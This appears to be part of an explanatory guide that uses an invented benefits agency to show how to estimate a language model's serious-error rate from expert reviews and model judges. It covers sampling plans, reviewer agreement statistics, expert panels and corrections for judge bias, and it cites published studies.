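Synthetic cases can reveal that a draft contradicts itself or fails to apply a clear rule. Only a qualified person can judge whether a draft's interpretation of an unclear part of the new law is sensible, and the agency has few such people. If a careful review takes ten minutes (an invented figure, like the others in this example), reviewing 600 drafts takes 100 hours. So the agency has to plan who will review, which drafts they will read, and what it may conclude if they find nothing seriously wrong.

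### Who counts as an expert

Nobody has years of experience with a month-old law, but the agency can find people who know part of the subject, such as caseworkers who have handled older benefits, welfare-rights lawyers, retired appeal judges and the officials who drafted the law. The drafters know what the government meant, though a court may interpret the words differently.

Job titles are a poor guide to who will review well. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 medical studies that relied on panels to diagnose patients, and found that many called their panel members experts but gave little or no information to support this. The agency can instead test candidates by planting errors in drafts for its synthetic cases, which have definite answers, and seeing who finds them. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026),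 a review of research on grading written legal answers, describes a similar practice in high-stakes exams. Examiners grade the same scripts at the start to align their standards, and later receive hidden scripts with known scores, which show whether anyone has become stricter or more lenient.

Such a test can't identify who reads the unclear clauses correctly. For those clauses, the agency needs people who didn't all learn the law from the same guidance. Medical panels often lack this variety. *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies*, by Kellerhuis, Jenniskens and colleagues, reviewed 318 studies from 2012 to 2022. In 63% of them, the panel members all had the same kind of expertise, and only 23% had mixed panels.

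The assurance case should state who the reviewers were. In *The LEADING guideline*, Eijsbroek, Kjell and colleagues (2025) list 20 items that researchers should report when they rely on expert assessments, including the experts' training, blinding and conflicts of interest. They checked 30 published studies, which left out a third of these items on average. For the agency, the obvious conflict would be having a reviewer who helped build the system.

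### Choosing the drafts

A random sample uses most of the experts' time on ordinary drafts. If one draft in ten concerns a deadline or the household clause, 300 random drafts will include only about 30 of them. The agency can review more of the risky drafts and still estimate the overall rate, provided that it picks at random within each type and reweights the results afterwards. Suppose it reviews 300 drafts from a month's 10,000 in this way:

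| Type of draft | Drafts in the month | Reviewed | Serious errors found | Drafts that each review represents | Estimated serious errors in the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 1,000 | 200 | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Other | 9,000 | 100 | 0 | 90 | 0 |

The raw error rate is 4 in 300, or 1.3%, but the reweighted estimate is 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%. That estimate is fragile because one serious error among the 100 ordinary drafts would have added 90 errors to the estimated monthly total and raised the rate to 1.1%. Reweighting also requires knowing each draft's chance of being selected, so it can't correct a sample that an expert assembled by browsing for suspicious drafts.

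Risk-weighted sampling is good for finding faults, but it can make a low error rate harder to demonstrate. If the experts had found no serious errors of either type, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would have been about 2.7%, because 100 clean drafts are weak evidence about the other 9,000. With 300 drafts drawn at random from the whole month, it would have been about 1%. The agency should therefore use a plain random sample for its main claim and set aside hours to check the drafts marked as risky in its hazard log.

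The agency also needs extra drafts for small groups. To meet its 2% limit for non-citizens, it needs 149 clean drafts for that group. Non-citizens send only 4% of the questions, so a random sample of 598 drafts will include about 24 for them. The agency can draw another 125 at random from that group and leave those extra drafts out of the overall estimate.

Leaving out all the apparently safe drafts would be a mistake, though a common one in medicine. *Symptom checkers*, a paper on software that tells people how urgently to seek care, found no study in the reviews it covered that had examined even a random subset of the people sent away as low priority, who are the ones a missed emergency would harm. *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria* describes a better design for screening children for rheumatic heart disease. Every child who screened positive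 had a full heart scan, and so did a random sample of those who screened negative. The researchers then used the other children's screening results, age, sex, weight and school grade to estimate statistically what full scans would have shown.

### What a clean sample shows

The 95% upper bound p for n random drafts without a serious error is roughly 3 divided by n, and logarithms show why:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

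When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. Some statisticians prefer a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% in each tail and changes the 3 to about 3.7. The agency would then need 736 clean drafts instead of 598, so it should say which interval it uses.

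Suppose experts review 300 random drafts and find 12 errors, none of them serious. The overall error rate is probably near 4%, with an upper bound of 6.4%. The upper bound for serious errors is 3/300, or 1%. At that rate, there would be 100 harmful drafts a month, twice what the agency will tolerate.

It is tempting to argue that if none of 12 errors was serious, serious errors must be very rare. But 12 is a small sample of errors. Up to 22% of all errors could be serious and still leave a 5% chance of finding none among 12, and 22% of 4% is about 0.9%. The minor errors are more useful as clues. An out-of-date address may come from an old document that also contains an old deadline. If the agency removes that document, however, it needs a fresh sample for its claim about the error rate. (The 300 grades can also help to correct a model judge.)

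Even a good system can fail a test that allows no serious errors. If the true rate is 0.1%, a fifth of the limit, a sample of 598 will contain at least one serious error 45% of the time. A larger sample can allow for some bad luck. Each of these plans gives a bound of 0.5% or less if the system passes:

| Serious errors allowed | Random drafts needed | Chance of passing with a true rate of 0.1% |
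|---|---|---|
| 0 | 598 | 55% |
| 1 | 947 | 76% |
| 2 | 1,258 | 87% |

The agency has to choose a plan before the review starts. If it began with the 598-draft plan and extended the sample to 947 drafts whenever it found one serious error, a system with a true serious-error rate of exactly 0.5% would have about a 7.6% chance of passing, rather than 5%.

### Errors that reviewers miss

These bounds assume that reviewers catch every serious error. If they catch only a share s, they observe a rate of s × p, so the agency has to divide its bound by s. With 600 clean reviews, the bound is 0.498% if reviewers miss nothing. If they miss a fifth of serious errors, the bound rises to 0.498% ÷ 0.8, or about 0.62%, which is above the 0.5% limit. The agency would then need 748 clean reviews to meet the limit.

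The figure of one fifth for errors that reviewers miss is an assumption, and the agency should measure the real figure by planting errors in the sample. If reviewers catch 32 of 40 planted errors, or 80%, their true catch rate could still plausibly be as low as two thirds. The upper bound on the model's error rate from 600 clean reviews would then be about 0.75%.

Adding a second reader is an inefficient way to make up for random lapses. If two people each independently miss a fifth of serious errors, both miss 4% of them. The agency would then need 623 clean drafts, or 1,246 readings, compared with 748 readings by one person. But a second reader also helps show how much the first one misses on real drafts. Suppose two people read the 300 drafts separately. One marks 10 as wrong and the other marks 8, with 6 in common, which makes the 12 errors in the example. The first reader caught 6 of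 the 8 errors the second found, or 75%. If their misses are independent, the total number of errors is about 10 × 8 ÷ 6, or 13, so roughly one escaped both of them. The true number is probably higher, because an error that is hard for one expert to see tends to be hard for another.

Adding readers or enlarging the sample does not help catch misreadings that experts share with the model. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that mistakes in a reference standard can make a test look better or worse than it is, depending on whether the test and the standard tend to err on the same patients. If 2% of the agency's drafts depended on a clause that both the model and the experts misread, the true rate of serious errors could be 2%, and experts could review every draft without finding one.

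### Blinding and adjudication

A reviewer who knows too much about where a draft came from may not judge it on its merits. Nagl cites evidence that graders tend to give grades close to one they have already seen, and that they give higher marks to longer answers and to legal jargon. Language models can produce long answers and legal jargon in any quantity.

The agency can keep each reviewer from seeing the other's grade or any automatic check's rating of the draft. It can also mix in replies that caseworkers wrote, in the same format, so that reviewers don't know which ones came from the model. Reviewers may still recognize the model's replies by their style, but including caseworkers' replies also lets the agency estimate how often its caseworkers make serious errors, which it needs for its comparison.

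Reviewers can't avoid seeing the draft itself, and a confident draft may persuade them, much as wrong suggestions misled the caseworkers in the experiment by Gosciak and colleagues. Medical researchers worry about a related problem, incorporation bias, in which a panel gives too much weight to the result of the test it is supposed to check. The panel had seen that result in 18% of the studies that Kellerhuis and colleagues reviewed. They generally recommend withholding it, but accept that a panel with less information may diagnose less accurately. Bertens and colleagues describe a compromise in which the panel diagnoses first without the test result and then again with it. For some questions, the agency's experts could likewise write down the verdict, the amount and the deadline before opening the draft. If they often abandon their own answers after reading it, somebody should check whether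 the draft corrected or misled them.

When two reviewers disagree, a third person can decide. The heart-screening study used a panel of seven, who did not know the screening results. At least two of them read each scan, and another member settled any disagreement. This arrangement never questions a mistake that both readers make. The agency should therefore send the adjudicator some drafts that both reviewers passed, chosen at random and mixed with the disputed ones so that the adjudicator can't tell them apart. Managers should have no power to change a grade. (Releases that went ahead over experts' objections belong with the published incidents.)

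If two readings of every draft would take too long, one person can read all 600 and a colleague can reread every draft that person marked as wrong, plus 100 of the others. At an error rate of 4%, this adds about 124 readings, which take 21 hours instead of the 100 hours needed to reread every draft. However, rereading 100 unmarked drafts can reveal a careless reviewer but not a rare kind of miss.

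### Correcting agreement for chance

When errors are rare, raw agreement between reviewers can be high even if they often disagree about which drafts are wrong. The two people who read the 300 drafts gave the same grade to 294 (98%), but they agreed on only 6 of the 12 drafts that either of them marked wrong.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that two people would reach by chance if each kept to their own proportions of passes and fails:

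κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

One reader failed 10 of the 300 drafts and the other failed 8. By chance they would both fail a draft 0.09% of the time and both pass it 94.09% of the time, so chance agreement is 94.18%. Kappa is therefore (0.98 − 0.9418) ÷ (1 − 0.9418), or about 0.66, which is respectable but much less reassuring than the observed agreement of 98%.

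The same gap between raw agreement and kappa appears in real reviews. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians graded answers from five models to open clinical questions. Their raw agreement ranged from 80% to 89%, while kappa ranged from 0.56 to 0.66. The gap was widest for the two models that had only 14% and 17% of their answers correct.

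When nearly all grades are the same, kappa can understate how much reviewers agree, as it did for the two safety experts who scored defeaters. If neither reviewer fails any draft, kappa can't be calculated. The agency should therefore publish the full counts of agreements and disagreements alongside kappa.

Researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC) for grades on a scale. It is roughly the share of the variation in grades that comes from differences between the answers rather than from the graders, so a value of 1 means the graders add no noise.

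### How closely professionals agree

Law exams are probably the closest parallel to the agency's drafts, since examiners also judge how well prose applies law to facts. Nagl reports a 1968 experiment in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. One professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, and the average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96. In a German study, 15 or 16 people graded each of 15 practice scripts on a scale of 0 to 18 points, and the highest and lowest grades for a script differed by 6.47 points on average. The gap between extremes overstates how far two typical graders differ, but a claimant's letter may have only one reader. More recently, three reviewers graded German case solutions blind, and the ICC for a single reviewer was 0.63.

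The figures for the American professors fit a standard formula, in which the average of k graders has a reliability of kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the reliability of a single grader. With r at 0.58, two graders reach 0.73, three reach 0.81 and 17 reach 0.96, so most of the gain comes from the first few. The formula applies to differences between graders that cancel out when averaged, so reliability would stay high even if all the graders shared a misreading.

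Agreement also depends on the question experts are asked. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 items for different forms of emotional support. Their kappa was 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing a problem and 0.40 for endorsing what the user had said. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) compared doctors with two AI systems in 10 scenarios, each played separately by two patient actors. The ranking of the doctors and the two systems was more consistent across actors with scoring guides written for the particular case than with several broader ratings. The agency's reviewers will probably agree more often on "Does the draft state the deadline?" than on "Is this draft safe to send?"

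Specific questions don't remove all disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether AI answers to health questions met particular criteria. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Differences in leniency between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in their grades, and the choice of criterion explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or was noise. Removing the votes of seven unusually strict or lenient physicians cut the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points.

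Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, whereas real medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. The agency can give reviewers everything a caseworker would see about the claimant, but it shouldn't expect this to reduce disagreement much, because avoidable uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation.

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found a problem in mental health that is harder to resolve. Three psychiatrists used a shared scoring guide to rate 360 model answers on eight aspects of safety and quality. The intraclass correlation (ICC), a measure of agreement between raters, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and agreement was lowest on suicide and self-harm. The psychiatrists differed consistently, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Interviews suggested that each had a coherent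 view of good care, with one prioritizing safety, another patient engagement, and the third attention to culture.

The contrast with HealthBench may arise because its physicians answered yes or no to particular criteria, while the psychiatrists made broad judgments on scales. With only three psychiatrists, each one's personal views also strongly affect the result. Still, the agency could easily have one reviewer who wants every possible warning in a letter and another who fears that warnings will put eligible people off applying. Averaging their grades would produce a standard that neither holds. Somebody has to decide how many warnings a letter should carry and write that decision into the scoring guide.

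### Drafts with more than one reasonable grade

Sometimes a single expert can see two defensible grades for the same draft, but a form that offers only "pass" and "fail" cannot record this. A "pass" may mean that the draft is clearly acceptable or that the expert hesitated and had to pick something. Guerdan and colleagues call this format forced choice and compare it with a response set, in which the rater ticks every grade that would be reasonable.

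Forcing experts to choose a single grade can distort the choice of a model judge. Suppose two judges grade the same 100 drafts as "pass" or "fail". Eighty drafts have one correct grade. Both grades are reasonable for the other 20, but experts usually choose "pass" when they have to pick one. Judge A grades all 80 clear drafts correctly and fails the other 20. Judge B gets 10 of the clear drafts wrong and passes the other 20. Judge B looks better because it matches the experts' forced choices on about 90 drafts, while A matches them on about 80. But if the judges are scored against response sets, which include every reasonable grade for each draft, A makes no mistakes and B makes 10.

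The 34% gap that Guerdan and colleagues first reported came from a single task. The version published at NeurIPS, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. In that version, judges chosen with the usual forced-choice approach performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. That is the worst case, so an organisation with mostly clear-cut grades should expect a smaller gap.

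Response sets also affect the error rate, because the organisation has to decide how much support a grade needs before it counts. Suppose that in 3 of the 300 drafts an expert ticked both "serious" and "not serious". If the agency counts these as serious, its estimate is 1% and its upper bound is about 2.6%. If it doesn't, the estimate is 0% and the upper bound is 1%. The agency can't use a statistical method to make this decision, though its rule about unsettled clauses already covers many such drafts.

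Another rule, from German exam law, would be unsuitable for checking a model's answers. As Nagl explains, examiners may not mark a defensible, consistently argued solution as wrong. This is fair to students, who deserve credit for a good argument even if a court later rejects it, but a claimant who relies on the same argument may lose the money at stake.

### What a panel's agreement proves

Medicine has long experience of building a reference standard (the diagnosis against which researchers score a test) when no single test can be trusted. The usual solution is a panel, most often of two or three people. Kellerhuis and colleagues distinguish four ways of reaching a decision:

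- In an independent panel, the members judge separately and a rule such as a majority vote combines their answers (33% of the studies).
- In a consensus panel, they discuss every case (27%).
- In a staged panel, they judge separately and then discuss the cases on which they differ (11%).
- In a tiebreaker panel, another expert decides those cases (8%).

The method was unclear in the remaining studies. The review doesn't establish which method is most accurate, and Kellerhuis and colleagues say that even the effect of adding panel members needs more research. A staged panel would suit the agency because it saves discussion time and preserves the independent grades. Discussion can correct an oversight, but a senior or persuasive member can also sway the others.

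*Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies* reports a trial of the staged method. Three experts separately diagnosed 11 written cases of suspected brain disease and then discussed their differences. Average consensus rose from 52% to 94%, but average confidence didn't rise from its initial 85%. With only 11 cases and no independent check on the diagnoses, the trial can't show whether the answers became more accurate.

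A panel should therefore record its doubts. *A Novel Host-Proteome Signature for Distinguishing between Acute Bacterial and Viral Infections* describes a panel of three physicians who could label a patient's infection "indeterminate". The physicians did not see one another's labels or the results of the new test. Jenniskens, Naaktgeboren and colleagues, in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers* (2018), set up a simulation to show how forcing a panel to say yes or no can bias a test's measured accuracy. Yet only about 5% of the studies Kellerhuis and colleagues reviewed asked panel members how certain they were.

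Some of those studies dropped the patients on whom the panel disagreed. Kellerhuis and colleagues strongly advise against this, because it removes the hardest cases and makes the test look too accurate. If the agency left out 30 of 600 drafts because its experts disagreed about them, and found no serious errors in the other 570, it would get an upper bound of about 0.5% on the rate of serious errors. But if all 30 contained serious errors, the rate in the full sample would be 5%.

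Agreement is also weaker evidence when the panel and the test rely on the same ideas. *Reply to Schouten et al*, part of an exchange about criteria for diagnosing chronic pain, concedes that this overlap may have inflated the agreement between the criteria and the experts. The same problem arises when the agency's experts and its model rely on the same guidance.

Medical panels often know things that the test under study could not have shown, such as scans, other test results and how the patient fared later. The experts in the trial on brain disease had two years of follow-up. The agency's panel, by contrast, has the same statute and guidance as the model and doesn't yet know how the claims turned out. Its agreement can establish that informed people, reading separately, found a draft acceptable, but not that a court will agree with them.

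For each draft, the panel can record which clause the answer depends on and which reading of that clause the grade assumes. When the first appeal ruling rejects a reading, staff can then find the affected drafts, change their grades and recalculate the error rate without asking the experts to reread all 600.

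## Using other models as judges

The agency's experts need 100 hours to review 600 drafts, so they would need nearly 1,700 hours to review all 10,000 drafts from a month. A model judge can grade them all within hours, but it makes mistakes, and no one can tell how many from its grades alone. The research organisation RAND reports that existing methods of grading with models are biased and diverge from expert judgment, particularly in specialised scientific or safety-critical fields.

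The agency can learn more from a judge if it has expert grades to check the judge against. Its experts have already graded 300 drafts, which it can use to estimate how often the judge errs and correct for that. Without expert grades, it could only compare judges with one another.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Suppose two judges grade drafts as right or wrong, each is correct with probability a, and their mistakes are independent. They agree whenever both are correct or both are mistaken:

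agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

If they agree on 82% of drafts, a must be 90%, because 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. Nobody has to grade a single draft to work this out. (The equation has a second solution, a = 10%, so one also has to assume that the judges do better than guessing.)

In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene turned this idea into a general method for annotators who differ in reliability. The analyst takes the majority vote as a provisional answer for each item and estimates how often each annotator departs from those answers. The analyst then gives the more reliable annotators more weight, which changes some of the answers, and repeats the estimation and weighting until the answers settle. Medical statisticians use closely related latent class models for diagnostic tests when no perfect test exists. The "latent class" is the patient's unobserved true condition.

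Estimating a model's error rate from pass-or-fail grades without ground truth takes at least three judges. The unknowns are the true error rate and each judge's sensitivity and specificity. With two judges there are five unknowns, but the grades can form only four patterns, whose shares must add up to 100%, so the data provide only three independent values. With three judges there are seven unknowns and eight patterns, which provide seven independent values, just enough to solve for the unknowns.

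With three judges, the agency could estimate its error rate without any expert. The estimate assumes that the judges err independently. Among wrong drafts, one judge's miss must not make another's more likely, and the same must hold for false alarms on sound drafts. *Evaluating Multiple Models Using Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) calls this a strong assumption and notes that many later methods inherit it, although machine-learning classifiers are likely to make correlated predictions.

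Even a moderate correlation between judges' mistakes can make the judges look much more accurate than they are. Suppose two judges are each right on 80% of drafts, and a shared blind spot makes both wrong on 10%. If the rest of their mistakes are independent, they agree on about 82% of drafts. Under the formula, which assumes that all mistakes are independent, that agreement implies 90% accuracy, so the estimated error rate is half the real one.

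A clause that everyone misreads, the agency's main worry, causes a worse problem. Suppose (the figures are invented, like all the agency's) that 400 of the 10,000 drafts are wrong. The drafting model made an ordinary mistake in 200 of them, such as quoting an old income limit, and each of three judges independently catches 90% of these. The other 200 misread the household clause in the same way the judges do, so each judge flags only 2% of them, the same rate at which it flags sound drafts. The grades will look exactly as they would if only 200 drafts were wrong. A latent class model will fit them perfectly and put the error rate at 2% when it is 4%, and each judge's sensitivity at 90% when it is 46%. More drafts will narrow the margin of error around the wrong figure, and a fourth judge with the same misreading will appear to confirm it.

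### Evidence that models share mistakes

Recent evidence on how independent real judges are is discouraging. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, gave eight models a research goal and some results and asked which direction to pursue next. The models picked the direction that the human authors had written in 45% to 67.5% of cases. In another 15% to 36.2% they consistently preferred something else, and some of these preferences recurred across models. Trehan and Chopra don't treat the human authors' choices as objectively correct, so departing from them isn't necessarily a mistake. But a method that treats agreement as a sign of accuracy would still go wrong, because here the models agree for some other reason.

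*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tested models on items with a known answer. It paired experiment proposals reconstructed from published machine learning papers with versions containing a deliberate methodological flaw. To pass a pair, a model had to pick the sounder version regardless of which came first. Opus 5 did so for 77.9% of the 1,858 pairs. Some of the failures may be due to invalid pairs, since a human check suggested that about 86% were valid.

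The pattern of mistakes matters more for the agency than the score. The models' choices depended heavily on the order of presentation, and they favoured flawed designs that looked more specific, transparent or conventional. If several judges share a bias towards specific-looking text, they will tend to pass the same bad drafts. A letter that gives a precise but wrong deadline may well score higher than one that correctly tells the claimant the deadline is unsettled.

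### Ranking systems without knowing their error rates

The agency may want to know something more modest, such as which of two versions of its system makes fewer errors. In *LLMs Judging LLMs*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) worked out when this ranking is identifiable from judges' scores without any expert grades, meaning that an unlimited amount of such data would be enough to determine it.

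For pass-or-fail grades, the answer is yes under two assumptions. The judge must do better than chance, and it must have the same sensitivity and specificity for every system it grades, which Vossler and colleagues call strong constancy. The reason is visible in the formula for the share of drafts that a judge flags:

share flagged = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true error rate

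If a judge beats chance and has the same sensitivity and specificity for every system, the share of drafts it flags rises with the error rate, so the system with more flagged drafts has more errors. This ranking doesn't require knowing the judge's sensitivity or specificity. If those values differ between the judge's own outputs and other models' outputs, the ranking is still identifiable with at least two judges and four systems.

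A ranking is not an error rate, however. Suppose the judge flags 6% of version A's drafts and 9% of version B's. Several very different judges could have produced those figures:

| Judge's sensitivity | Judge's specificity | True error rate of A | True error rate of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 6% | 9% |
| 83% | 97.2% | 4% | 7.7% |
| 83% | 94% | 0% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 100% | 12% | 18% |

A is better in every row, but the agency can't tell whether A is flawless or gets one draft in eight wrong. The agency's 0.5% limit is absolute, so a ranking can help it choose a version to test but can't show that the version meets that limit.

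With three or more levels of score, even the ranking can be out of reach. Vossler and colleagues prove that for such scales there are systems whose order nobody can recover from the judges' scores alone, however many items the judges grade and even if strong constancy holds. An invented case shows how this happens. A judge scores 100 drafts from each version as 1 (serious error), 2 (minor flaw) or 3 (sound):

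| Version | Drafts scored 1, 2 and 3 | Average if the judge is always right | Average if the judge scores a third of minor flaws as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16, 6, 78 | 2.62 | 2.65 |
| B | 12, 18, 70 | 2.58 | 2.67 |

A is better if the judge is always right, but B is better if the judge is too harsh on minor flaws, because many of B's apparent serious errors are then really minor. The scores are equally consistent with both possibilities. Averaging several judges' scores doesn't solve the problem, because all of the judges might be too harsh. The agency should therefore prefer a series of yes-or-no questions, which many practitioners already favour from experience, to a five-point scale.

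Vossler and colleagues also offer a practical check, which is to vary the assumptions about the judges' quality and see whether the ranking changes. Across five sets of test questions, the ranking was robust on some, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), but not on Omni-MATH (competition mathematics).

In practice, it is doubtful that a judge is equally accurate on different models' answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how well two judges graded answers from two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions with known answers. The measure was Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which is the multiplier in the formula above. It is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. On mathematics,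 where the two models had almost identical accuracy, the same judge's raw grades put one of them 4.6 percentage points behind. An agency that used raw grades to compare two versions of similar accuracy could easily choose the worse one.

### The No-Data Algorithm

De Wynter (2025), in *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators*, makes a bolder proposal, an algorithm that is meant to establish whether a judge is trustworthy without any labelled data. It borrows from zero-knowledge proofs in cryptography, in which one party convinces another that it knows a secret by answering unpredictable challenges. For each item it works like this:

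1. The judge receives the item and a rubric, which is a list of yes-or-no criteria.
2. It produces a second item that should be equivalent under the rubric, together with a label, and may not change either afterwards.
3. A verifier, which can be a simple program or another model, picks one of two challenges at random. One checks that the parts of the two items meet the same criteria. The other checks that both items get identical answers to the whole list.
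4. If the judge fails, the verifier records a failure for that item. If it passes, they play another round, up to a fixed number r.

De Wynter proves that a judge without the relevant knowledge passes all r rounds with probability (1/4)ʳ, which is 1 in 64 for three rounds. The share of items on which the judge succeeds is then the measure of trust.

That figure assumes that the correct label follows from the rubric by a fixed rule. The theorem about accuracy also assumes that half the items belong to each class and that the judge bluffs on exactly the items it labels wrongly. The quarter depends on how hard it is to cheat. A judge that could always prepare for one of the two challenges would pass half the rounds, so it would escape detection over three rounds one time in eight.

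De Wynter's experiments show that a judge can be wrong without bluffing. In a test on strings of ones and zeros, a decision tree (a simple machine-learning model) was very good at producing equivalent strings and passed the challenges on 100% of items, but it labelled only 62% of the items correctly. On strings that followed rules it had never learned, it passed on about 5% of items. The pass rate therefore separated familiar from unfamiliar rules very well, but it did not show how accurate the judge was.

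A more realistic test used West Frisian, a language with hardly any labelled data. GPT-4.1 judged whether a chatbot's answers met six criteria, such as being in West Frisian and free of syntax errors. It passed the challenges on about 87% of items under that rubric and on about 1% under a deliberately mismatched one. Its accuracy against the labels of four native speakers was 76% under the first rubric and 52% under the mismatched one. This experiment also relied on labels, because De Wynter used some to choose the prompts.

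If the agency's rubric includes a mistaken rule for counting a lodger, a judge that applies the mistake faithfully will still pass every round. De Wynter accepts this, writing that the algorithm "measures what it is told to measure". The agency's drafts are also far from evenly split between right and wrong. The agency could still use the challenges to reject, with little effort, a judge that can't follow the rubric at all, before experts spend time on it.

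### Correcting a judge with 300 expert grades

Once experts have graded some drafts, the agency no longer has to assume anything about how judges agree. In the 300 drafts that its experts reviewed, they found 12 errors, none of them serious. The agency runs its judge on the same drafts, which makes them a calibration set:

| | Experts found an error | Experts found no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
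| Judge flagged the draft | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Judge passed the draft | 2 | 280 | 282 |
| Total | 12 | 288 | 300 |

The judge's sensitivity is 10/12, or 83.3%, and its specificity is 280/288, or 97.2%. Across the month's 10,000 drafts it flags 6%.

The 6% of drafts that the judge flags includes false alarms and leaves out missed errors, so it is not the true error rate, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) explain in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. For this judge, the two kinds of mistake cancel out only when the true error rate is about 14%. The judge overstates error rates below that level and understates those above it. The share of flagged drafts also understates improvement. If the agency cut its true error rate from 4% to 0.5%, that share would fall only from 6% to 3.2%.

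Lee and colleagues recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen devised in 1978 for medical screening. It solves the formula for the share flagged to find the true error rate:

error rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the agency this is (0.06 + 0.972 − 1) ÷ (0.833 + 0.972 − 1), or about 4%.

Prediction-powered inference is a newer method that doesn't use sensitivity or specificity. It takes the judge's figure for the whole month and subtracts the amount by which the judge overcounted in the calibration set:

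error rate = share flagged in the month − (share flagged in the calibration set − share that experts marked wrong)

This gives 6% − (6% − 4%), which is again 4%. The methods agree because the judge happened to flag 6% of both sets. If it had flagged 8% of the month's drafts, the sensitivity and specificity correction would have given 6.5%, prediction-powered inference 6%, and the expert grades alone still 4%.

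Both corrections estimate how many of the 10,000 drafts the experts would have marked wrong, so they carry over any misreading that the experts share. (Drafts with more than one reasonable grade need a rule of their own before they enter the calibration set.)

### How much the judge adds

The agency already had an estimate of 4% from its 300 expert grades. The purpose of adding 10,000 judge grades was to make that estimate more precise, which one can measure by the standard error, the typical size of an estimate's chance error. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the formulas. For the agency they work out as follows, with a last column showing how many expert grades would give the same precision without a judge:

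| Method | Standard error, in percentage points | Equivalent number of expert grades |
|---|---|---|
| 300 expert grades alone | 1.13 | 300 |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 1.31 | 225 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.07 | 333 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 0.85 | 525 |

Prediction-powered inference barely improves on the expert grades because it replaces one source of chance error with another of nearly the same size. The expert estimate is based on 12 errors in 300 drafts, and the correction is based on the 10 drafts where the judge and experts disagree. The method would save much expert time only if the judge disagreed with the experts much less often than the drafts contain errors.

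The sensitivity and specificity correction makes the estimate worse here because the agency knows both rates only roughly. With 8 false alarms in 288 sound drafts, the true specificity could easily be 96% instead of 97.2%. Using 96% in the formula lowers the estimated error rate from 4% to about 2.5%, and using 94% lowers it to zero. The confidence interval that Lee and colleagues propose accounts for this uncertainty and runs from about 1.3% to 7%, slightly wider than the roughly 2% to 7% from the expert grades alone.

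Chen and colleagues prove that, with large samples, prediction-powered inference is always the more precise of the two. They also show that for pass-or-fail grades its tuned version is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions. Tuning means weighting the judge's evidence according to how informative it is, in this case by about half. A calculation that needs no special software gives much the same answer. In the calibration set, 10 of the 18 flagged drafts and 2 of the 282 passed drafts were wrong. If the month's 600 flagged drafts and 9,400 passed drafts follow the same pattern, about 333 and 67 of them are wrong, for a total of 400, or 4%.

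A gain equivalent to 225 expert grades is worth having because it saves nearly 38 hours of review. But it applies to errors of all kinds, which occur in 4% of drafts, while the agency's limit concerns serious errors. The calibration set contains no serious errors, so the agency can't estimate how many its judge would miss. It also can't apply the sensitivity and specificity correction, because calculating sensitivity would mean dividing zero by zero. Planting serious errors in drafts would provide an estimate, but it might overstate the share the judge catches.

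Even knowing the judge's sensitivity to serious errors would help little. Suppose the judge detects serious errors as well as it detects other errors, and serious errors occur in 0.5% of drafts. The standard error from 300 expert grades alone would be about 0.41 percentage points. Tuned prediction-powered inference would lower it to 0.39, and the untuned version would raise it to 0.98, because nearly everything the judge flags would be a false alarm. These formulas are rough when errors are so rare, but the comparison is clear enough. The judge can't replace the 598 clean expert reviews that the agency needs.

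Judges help more when errors are common and each judgment comes with a confidence score. Shanmugam and colleagues combined 20 to 100 labelled examples with 1,000 unlabelled ones and used the probabilities that several classifiers assigned to each answer. On tasks such as predicting hospital admissions and detecting toxic comments, their estimates of classifier performance had about a fifth of the error of estimates from the labelled examples alone. The method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled examples come from the same population, which is another reason for the agency to draw its calibration set at random.

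### Reusing the grades for another version

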